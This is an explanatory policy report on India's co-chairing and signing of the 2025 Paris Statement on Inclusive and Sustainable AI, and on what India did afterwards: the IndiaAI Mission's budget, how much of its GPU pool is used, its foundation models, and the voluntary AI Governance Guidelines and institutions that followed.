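# India and the Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: what it signed and what it did next

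## What India signed in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India co-chaired it. The main document was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement). In its six numbered paragraphs, governments set out shared priorities on access to AI, openness, safety, work, energy and international cooperation. India signed, as did China, France, Germany, Japan and more than fifty other countries. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Statement is a political declaration and is not legally binding.

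Paris was the third in a series of AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The first two dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The French hosts widened the agenda to five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, according to *AI Action Summit*, a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Bletchley had room for 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

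### India as co-chair

India's part began well before the summit. Abhishek Singh of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads India's AI policy, and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired a working group on AI governance for seven months. Its members were 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the group's aim as finding points of consensus and mapping the fields and needs of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

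President Emmanuel Macron invited Prime Minister Narendra Modi to give the opening address at the plenary on 11 February, according to the Indian government's release *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, which also has the full speech. Modi began with an example of bias. He said an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will most likely draw a right-handed person, because right-handers dominate the training data. He then described what governments should build. "We must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency," he said, along with good, unbiased data sets and technology rooted in "local ecosystems". He wanted governance to include access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

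Modi called for "green power" but went further than usual by saying that models themselves must be "efficient and sustainable in size, data needs and resource requirements", noting that the human brain runs on less power than most lightbulbs. He was optimistic about work, saying that technology changes the nature of jobs and creates new ones, so countries need to invest in skilling and re-skilling. The risks he named were cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes. His only reply to people who worry about machines surpassing human intelligence was that humans alone hold the key to their own future.

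A good part of Modi's speech described things India already had or had begun. He cited the country's digital public infrastructure, its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (a framework for sharing personal data with consent), a large language model in development, and a public-private scheme that offers start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. The computing scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI spending programme, which dates from March 2024, eleven months before the speech.

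In his closing address, also on PMINDIA, Modi welcomed the decision to set up an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI". He also called for the Global Partnership on AI to include more of the Global South and offered to host the next summit. Modi inaugurated that summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 (PMINDIA, 2026).

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 contains three principles, covering science, solutions and policy standards. The solutions principle focuses on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The signatories did not define an open model, but the term commonly covers at least open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since each country's own rules take precedence, a government could restrict such models heavily and still comply with the statement. The paragraph also includes the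 principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", which leaves pace and method to each government.

In paragraph 2 the signatories described an approach that would make AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also stressed the urgent need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity. This passage is the closest to Modi's speech.

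Paragraph 3, the core of the statement, lists existing initiatives, including UN resolutions, the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and the work of the G7 and G20. It then sets out six priorities and three items "to deliver on these priorities". The items cover some priorities more fully than others.

| Priority | What the signatories attached to it |
|---|---|
| "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | A Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator |
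| AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | No delivery item of its own; some general language in paragraph 5 |
| Conditions for innovation, while "avoiding market concentration" | No delivery item of its own |
| Deployment that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets" | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" | An observatory on AI's energy impact, and further discussion |
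| International cooperation on governance | Support in paragraph 4 for processes already agreed at the UN |

The platform is the most substantial of the three delivery items, and the one in which India had a named role. It is meant to support digital public goods and to help projects with data, model development, audit, computing power, talent and financing. A footnote in Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists nine founding members: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Neither the footnote nor the statement's paragraph on the platform includes a sum of money.

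The energy item is less substantial. The signatories recorded that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", and that this had led to sharing knowledge, promoting an international discussion and "welcoming" an observatory with the International Energy Agency. The statement doesn't limit data centres' electricity use or emissions, or require anyone to report them. On jobs, the signatories recognised a need to improve shared knowledge through the network of observatories, and to use AI to improve productivity, skills, working conditions and social dialogue. A government could meet both items largely by collecting and exchanging information.

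In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" that includes safety, human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both of which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed in its Global Digital Compact.

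One sentence that probably concerns India changed late in the drafting. In a version dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories say that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which appears to refer to the working group under Singh and Verdier. The adopted text replaces this with a sentence in which the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.

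Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety in three sentences. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In the third sentence, the only one in the Statement that opens with "We will", they promised to continue existing work, both to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and on transparency. Paragraph 6 lists upcoming follow-up events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference.

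A footnote restricts the Statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", so the commitments made by India and the other signatories don't cover military AI. The text also has no deadline, numerical target, reporting procedure or means of enforcement. It would therefore be hard to show that a government had breached any particular line, even if it acted against the spirit of the Statement.

### Who signed

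Published counts of the signatories differ, mostly because they were made at different times. The copy of the statement from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) gave the same count on the evening of 11 February. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives "60 countries", apparently counting the two unions as countries. Digital Watch's early list omits Cambodia and repeats Estonia, so it names 57 different countries. It also includes organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

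The Élysée said more countries could sign in the hours after the event, the Deccan Herald reported. The later official list has 61 countries, the African Union Commission and the European Union. It omits three names from the Canadian copy (South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican) and adds six others.

The official version also has a footnote that a quick reader could mistake for a list of signatories. It lists the members of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an earlier initiative on development and climate finance that paragraph 1 cites. The United Kingdom appears there because it is a member of the pact, but it did not sign the Statement.

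### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reported. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard"; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must stay free of "ideological bias"; and the administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path". He sided with Modi on the last point and said he appreciated Modi's remarks on jobs.

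Secondhand accounts are more specific, though they do not quite agree. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, all of which are in the text. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *The Paris Summit* that the delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The adopted Statement does not mention existential risk, so either that objection concerned something said in negotiation or the account is mistaken.

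Britain did explain itself, and its complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but felt it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Britain kept to this position in later answers to Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written reply of 7 March, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all parts, and that it had signed other summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the points about governance and security almost word for word in a letter of 24 July.

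None of the three statements identifies a passage that Britain rejected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. Whatever Britain's motive, its complaint that the Paris text lacks practical clarity is fair. The same lack of clarity makes it hard to judge whether a signatory such as India has kept its word.

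### The argument over safety

Critics objected to the text before anyone had signed it. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January that was nearly identical to the final version. The article's main criticism was that the draft did not follow through on the Seoul summit, where governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. Neither the draft nor the adopted Statement contains thresholds or a plan for developing them. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called on countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of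 the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said beforehand that France was broadening the conversation and that safety remained one of the five themes. She thought there was "no evidence" at the time for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and compared the mood around Bletchley to "science fiction". In her view, companies had already made plenty of commitments, and the useful work was to make these compatible with one another and with existing rules. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Macron favoured less red tape but insisted in his closing address that "we need a trustworthy AI".

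In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, outside experts Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from the earlier summits' idea of AI safety but judged the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

CSIS's remark that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is too strong, since the statement mentions safety in its priorities and in paragraph 5. But Bouverot's defence justifies the summit's agenda better than the statement's text. The summit could have broadened the conversation without dropping the thresholds, and on the more immediate harms she wanted to emphasise, such as job losses and energy use, the signatories mostly agreed to gather information.

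### Testing a promise with no targets

With so little in the Statement to measure against, a list of Indian AI policies that match its themes would prove very little. Three questions, put to each commitment, make the comparison stricter:

- **Did India's policy exist before Paris?** The IndiaAI Mission did. It can show that India's conduct fits the Statement, but the Statement cannot have caused it.
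- **Is there money, law or an institution behind it?** The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, came after Paris but are voluntary, as is the New Delhi Declaration that followed India's own summit.
- **Is there a measured result?** A budget or a launch date is an announcement. Computing time that researchers have actually used, or electricity that data centres have actually saved, would count as a result.

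## Openness and inclusion: the IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, eleven months before the Paris Statement. The mission covers much of what the statement's signatories promised on access, including affordable computing, home-grown models and shared data.

India also did much of the groundwork before the Paris summit, and afterwards it mostly carried out existing plans. MeitY invited bids from computing suppliers in August 2024 and had 19 by the end of November, according to its *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to Parliament. Early in 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that suppliers were offering more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. He also called for proposals for Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, according to a release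 from NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division.

### The money

The Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is 10 million), or roughly $1.2 billion. MeitY divided it among seven pillars and a small line for overheads:

| Pillar | ₹ crore | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Access to GPUs |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian foundation models |
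| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Funding for AI start-ups |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Degrees, fellowships, data labs |
| Application Development | 689.05 | 6.6% | AI for health, farming, government and so on |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Public data in usable form |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Tools for auditing, privacy and bias |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% | |

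The Mission has spent money far more slowly than its headline budget would imply. It spent ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, it will have used only about 18% of its total budget in three of its five years.

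The money has arrived even more slowly. IndiaAI, the unit that runs the Mission, had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the total, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles the Mission's parliamentary disclosures. ThePrint reported that a parliamentary committee partly blamed MeitY for the funding gaps, saying the ministry "has not been able to convince the Ministry of Finance" to provide enough at the budget stage.

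### How the subsidy works

The state mostly subsidises the use of GPUs instead of buying them. Private cloud companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets its price. The state then pays part of the bill for start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and government agencies that IndiaAI has approved.

In March 2025 the average winning bid was ₹115 for an hour on one GPU, and the government offered to pay up to 40% of the cost, according to its reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), Parliament's upper house. With the full subsidy, a user would pay ₹69, close to the ₹65 that officials usually quote. The ₹65 figure is an average, and the chips that matter most for training large models cost more. The subsidised price of an Nvidia H100 was ₹92 an hour in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The winning bid for the newer Nvidia B200 was ₹323, so it would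 cost about ₹194 with the same 40% discount.

Companies building foundation models may get better terms. The state covers their whole computing bill, according to an unnamed person cited in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. But the reported terms for Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up and the best-known of these companies, look like the ordinary 40% subsidy, with the government covering ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore bill. In return, the government is set to receive a 1–2% stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

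### How much of the computing India uses

The Mission had onboarded 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Outlook Respawn's *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) reported that the Mission's portal still listed just over 38,000 in July, against a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. A bidding round for 10,000 more was under way in October. Even with all of those installed, India would have less than half of its target.

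By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI of a minister's reply. That is 2.8% of the roughly 333 million GPU-hours that 38,000 GPUs would supply if they ran around the clock for a year (38,000 × 8,760).

The 9.3 million hours are a total for projects of varying length, not a yearly rate, and they almost certainly leave out most of the computing for foundation models. They therefore do not show that 97% of the chips sit idle. Sarvam's reported allocation alone, 4,096 H100s for six months, comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects.

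The subsidy totals support this. The IndiaAI portal's *Number of Our Users* page lists ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidy allocated so far. Even if all 9.3 million hours had been on B200s and the state had paid the full price, the bill would have been only about ₹300 crore. Takshashila estimated in February that over 85% of the computing subsidy, then some ₹1,100 crore, had gone to Indian generative models. It called this money "disbursed", but IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all purposes by then, so most of it must have been promised but not yet paid.

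The 38,000 is also a poor measure of what is running. It counts GPUs that suppliers have agreed to provide, and installation has lagged. In June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. No comparable figure has followed, but there are three estimates of use:

- An IndiaAI letter to suppliers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng repeats, counted 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users (38%) and 7,418 actually in use (22%).
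- Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put use at a fifth in March.
- Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, and just over 300 users. This is also 38%, so it may be a count of assigned chips.

Actual use in early 2026 was therefore probably about a fifth of the pool, far more than 2.8% but still low for a scheme meant to relieve a shortage. Telecom Live blamed slow installation, a slow allocation process and users' lack of money. Takshashila suspected that bureaucracy was a cause, since start-ups need official recognition and a record in AI to apply.

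### Selling the surplus abroad

In October 2026 officials said the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell this capacity at commercial rates to anyone in the world. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one official told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Suppliers had asked for the change, and the government agreed so that the suppliers could stay profitable until Indian demand picks up.

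Two weeks later, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), also in Business Standard, described a shortage. Founders and investors said they wait three or four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay said "I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked." Both accounts can be true. Companies such as Juspay are trying to buy their own chips or secure them on the open market, whereas the Mission rents out a pool open only to approved applicants. If that is the explanation, India's problem is more poor access to chips than a lack of them, and selling the spare capacity abroad does not improve access.

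The government has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as people apply, which moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. Running all 10,000 continuously for five years at ₹115 an hour each would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the whole computing budget, so the government must either buy fewer hours, pay much less for them or find more money.

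### Which models are out, and how open they are

The Mission supports 20 foundation models, 12 large and 8 small, from 12 organisations. The table combines the August reply with the November list in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

| Builder | Released so far |
|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; Indus |
| BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay | Multilingual foundation models |
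| Gnani AI | A speech-to-speech model; language models still to come |
| Avataar AI | A video generator, apparently the one called Varya |
| Soket AI | EKA-1 |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
| Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra, Shodh AI | None listed; officials expect releases within 12–15 months |
| GenLoop, Intellihealth | None listed |

Half of the builders have therefore released something since Paris, but these releases are not necessarily open. The builders keep the intellectual property in their models, according to ANI's account of the reply, so each builder decides whether and how others may download, adapt or sell them. Neither list includes a licence or a description of training data. The government selected Sarvam in April 2025 to build an "open-source" family of models, according to veda.ng, but public funding doesn't by itself guarantee that a builder will release its weights,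 let alone its training data. An official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but didn't name a test.

The government may soon favour Indian ownership over openness. Officials said it could ask critical departments, including those in defence, to avoid all models from non-Indian companies. The Statement would allow this because it subjects open models to each country's own rules and does not cover military uses.

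The Mission's open-data effort is AIKosh, a website where people can download datasets and models. It was still a plan in December 2024, and by July 2025 it held over 3,000 datasets. Official counts for February 2026 differ. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published by the government's press office, PIB, lists more than 9,500 datasets, while another PIB document lists 7,541. Both list 273 models.

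AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, or fewer than three downloads per user. These numbers don't show whether anyone trained a useful model on the data. Privacy is also an open question. According to the news site MediaNama, cited by veda.ng, MeitY has not published a method for removing personal details from the public datasets.

### Languages and users

The strongest evidence on linguistic diversity comes from outside the Mission. Bhashini, a government translation platform dating from 2022, covers all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution and reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests in 2026, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). That is heavy use, but the figure doesn't show how many people benefit, because software sends the requests, often many for one person. Hundreds of other Indian languages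 are not on the constitutional list.

The Mission's own contribution is the group of models that Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen unveiled around the Delhi summit in February 2026. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) described them as spanning voice and language interfaces. Voice matters in India because many people can't easily type a question in English. Neither Madgula nor the minister reported how well the models work in each language.

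AI use in India is concentrated in big cities. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, by Nadkarni, cites an April 2026 OpenAI report that ten cities account for roughly half of the country's ChatGPT users but less than 10% of its people. Use is about three times as concentrated in India as in Brazil, Germany, Britain or the United States. The figures come from OpenAI and cover only its own product, but no Indian programme has published anything comparable. India also ranks among the top five countries for use of ChatGPT's reasoning features per paying user, so a small, urban group appears to be using AI intensively.

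Access to the Mission's GPUs is also uneven. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were with government bodies, 46 with start-ups and small firms and 27 with researchers, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The state thus has the most projects in a scheme that ministers usually describe as help for start-ups and academics. Business Standard reported in July that roughly 60% of demand comes from start-ups that run chatbots and similar services on finished models, and only a small part from companies training large models. Yet training Indian models takes most of the subsidy.

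### Computing against data

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, argues that the Mission pays for the wrong thing. He writes that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and a GPU is scrap within a decade, while recordings of Indian languages become harder to get as elderly speakers die and machine-written text fills the web. He would spend new money on fieldwork, on digitising court and land records and on All India Radio's tapes. The budget does favour computing, which gets 23 times as much as data.

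His claim about prices is weaker, at least for now. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February 2026 that rental prices were rising even for six-year-old GPUs, and Indian buyers report that prices for some chips have suddenly doubled or tripled. But a temporary shortage doesn't weaken the argument about languages, because a country can buy computing later but has to record speakers while they are alive.

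The government has responded partly with AIKosh and partly with a plan. In July 2026, Vaishnaw welcomed an industry proposal for "data trusts", which would hold sector-specific Indian datasets under rules on their use, and said a pilot could start at IIT Hyderabad, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). He gave no budget for the trusts. At the same meeting, he promised more computing capacity.

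### Nvidia and market concentration

PIB contrasts the Mission with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced infrastructure. This is partly true, because 15 companies now supply the GPUs and the subsidy lets small teams rent chips they could never afford to buy. But large groups still dominate. *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das, 2025) reports that Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta were among the firms that accounted for most of the 34,333 GPUs in the first two rounds.

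The Mission depends more heavily on the American firm Nvidia, whose H100 and H200 chips made up at least 77% of the 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round. Yotta has said it will spend more than $2 billion on Nvidia chips for a cluster in which Nvidia will run its own cloud service, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). In August 2026 Nvidia also bought a stake in Sarvam, the Mission's leading model builder, which was its first investment in an Indian company.

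Officials acknowledge the dependence. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The government accepts bids with AMD and Intel chips. In an August reply, Prasada cited 12 semiconductor projects, three already in commercial production, as a way to rely less on foreign technology, but he did not say that any would make GPUs.

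### Sarvam and the Chinese models

On 17 November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign AI, in remarks Business Standard published as *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same week Sarvam launched Token Factory, which sells access to its own model and to open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. An online backlash followed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

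The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support. According to Amar Ujala's Hindi newspaper report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government said its aid was for developing Indian models and that the company's commercial services were separate, while Sarvam said the platform runs on GPUs it bought with private investment. Outsiders can't easily check this, because IndiaAI's public records are designed to list what applicants receive, not how they use the GPU hours.

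If the account is right, the service fits the Statement's preference for open models fairly well. Sarvam hosts the Chinese models on computers in India, so customers need not send their data to China. The case against it is about industrial policy. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was meant to build, but they put more blame on a government that picks champions without building an industry around them. Sarvam's choice lends some support to their argument, because the company still found it worthwhile to sell other companies' models despite having subsidised chips, a prospective state shareholder and a valuation of $1.5 billion.

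### The Public Interest AI Platform

The Mission does little directly for other developing countries. Its subsidy is for Indian users, so a laboratory in Nairobi that rented the spare GPUs would pay the commercial rate. India's main commitment to other countries was joining the Public Interest AI Platform as a founding member.

The main organization carrying out that effort is Current AI, a foundation launched at the summit. It started with commitments of $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, and has a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. It is probably the "AI Foundation" that Modi welcomed in his closing address. India's part in it since then is hard to trace. MeitY drew up the Mission's budget before Current AI existed, and none of the seven pillars provides for it. Prasada's August 2026 account of the Mission is broad enough to cover hackathons and chip factories,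 but it mentions no payment, dataset or joint project for Current AI.

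## Ethics, rights and safety: from voluntary guidelines towards a law

Safety gets only 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, so India's record on ethics, rights and safety depends mostly on its rules and institutions. The main document, the voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law. Within eight months, MeitY's most senior civil servant had said that India probably did need one.

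### Who wrote the Guidelines

Work on the Guidelines began before the Paris summit. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A sub-committee of that group wrote a first draft, which MeitY published in January 2025, a month before the summit. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to turn the draft and comments into the final Guidelines.

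The annex on the committee lists eleven people. Most were government officials or advisers. The list also includes a partner in the law firm Trilegal and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. None is listed as coming from a human rights or consumer organisation.

One member was Abhishek Singh, who had co-chaired the working group on governance before the Paris summit, but the Guidelines mention neither Paris nor the Statement. They name the G20, the UN and the OECD as forums where India should stay active, and cite a G7 code of conduct as a model for voluntary commitments. The phrase "human rights" appears only in a definition of AI incidents borrowed from the OECD. The Guidelines recommend wider access to models but do not discuss open-source or open-weight ones. India's policy may still agree with the Statement, but there is little sign that the Statement influenced it.

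### The seven sutras

The Guidelines' seven principles, or sutras (a Sanskrit word for short rules), come from the financial sector. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published them in August 2025 for banks and lenders, and MeitY's drafters adapted them for the whole economy. Most of them match the Statement's adjectives fairly well:

| Paris Statement | Closest sutra | What the drafters wrote under it |
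|---|---|---|
| "trustworthy" | Trust is the Foundation | Without trust, the benefits won't reach people at scale |
| "human-centric" | People First | Humans should have final control "as far as possible" |
| "inclusive" | Fairness & Equity | Developers should test systems for bias, including against marginalised groups |
| "transparent" | Understandable by Design | Explanations for users and regulators, where technically feasible |
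| "safe, secure" | Safety, Resilience & Sustainability | Robust systems that detect anomalies and give early warnings |
| "ethical" | None of its own | "Ethical safeguards" appear under People First |
| "human rights based" | None | |
| "open" | None | |

The other two sutras are Accountability, meaning that responsibility should be clearly assigned, and Innovation over Restraint. The latter has some basis in the Statement, whose signatories also wanted good conditions for innovation. But the Indian drafters wrote that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint".

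Read literally, this applies only when other things are equal. In practice it probably has a wider effect, because regulators rarely know whether they are. The drafters also advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. That advice suits deepfakes, which are already hurting people, much better than it suits a powerful new model, whose harm may become evident only after its release.

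Vaishnaw, the IT minister, has gone further than the sutra. He said that "technology should be allowed to evolve first" and that India would tilt towards innovation whenever it conflicts with regulation, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

The guidelines address one frontier risk, loss of control over AI systems, which they list among six categories of risk. They propose human review at critical decision points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in algorithmic trading. These proposals are more specific than anything in the Statement's three sentences on trust and safety.

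### Existing law and graded liability

The drafters' main legal finding was that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". They argued that existing statutes cover many of the harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to using a deepfake to impersonate someone, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to companies that train models on personal data without consent, and the Consumer Protection Act applies to false advertising about AI products.

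The drafters also admitted gaps in existing law. Indian law bans doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, but the drafters warned that AI models that read medical scans could be misused to reveal it, and wanted the law reviewed. On discrimination by hiring software, they cited only laws on wages or on particular groups, such as disabled people, transgender people and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Their list, which was illustrative, included no general law against discrimination by private employers.

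The drafters proposed a graded liability system, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role in the supply chain, how risky the use is, and how much care it took. If a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, for example, a developer that had tested the tool and published its limits would presumably be less liable than a hospital that ignored those limits.

This principle is sensible but far from a rule, because the guidelines did not set out risk tiers, penalties or who would have to prove what in court. They also left open whether AI systems qualify for a protection in the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act shields online platforms from liability for what users post, provided the platform does not select the recipient or modify the content. According to the guidelines, this protection would not apply to many AI systems, since they generate or alter content themselves. The guidelines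 recommended amending the act to settle the matter.

The finding against a new law was conditional on "timely and consistent enforcement" of existing laws. India has not met that condition on data protection. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and the drafters counted on its Data Protection Board to investigate harm from AI-driven profiling. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised any of the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

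### A coordinating body without the regulators

The government has done the most on institutions, the first part of the Guidelines' action plan. On 13 April 2026 MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. It differs from the group the drafters proposed. The table compares their proposal with the membership listed in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, which draws on the official notification.

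| | Proposed group | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank), the scientific adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the national security secretariat |
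| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities, medical research, universities and others | None |

The regulators' absence matters most because the Guidelines rely on them. India's approach is to regulate uses of AI sector by sector, so the central bank would deal with an unfair lending model and the telecom regulator with a faulty network system. The AIGEG's terms of reference include coordinating policy across these regulators, but they are not members of the group. Nadkarni noted that their absence had raised questions about how complete the structure is.

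The group's membership has a reasonable defence, since a group of ten can decide faster than one of twenty, and regulators that sit under a minister may find it harder to act independently of that minister. Neither reason explains why the home ministry, which oversees policing, and the external affairs ministry are also missing. The group also has economic tasks, including assessing AI's effect on jobs.

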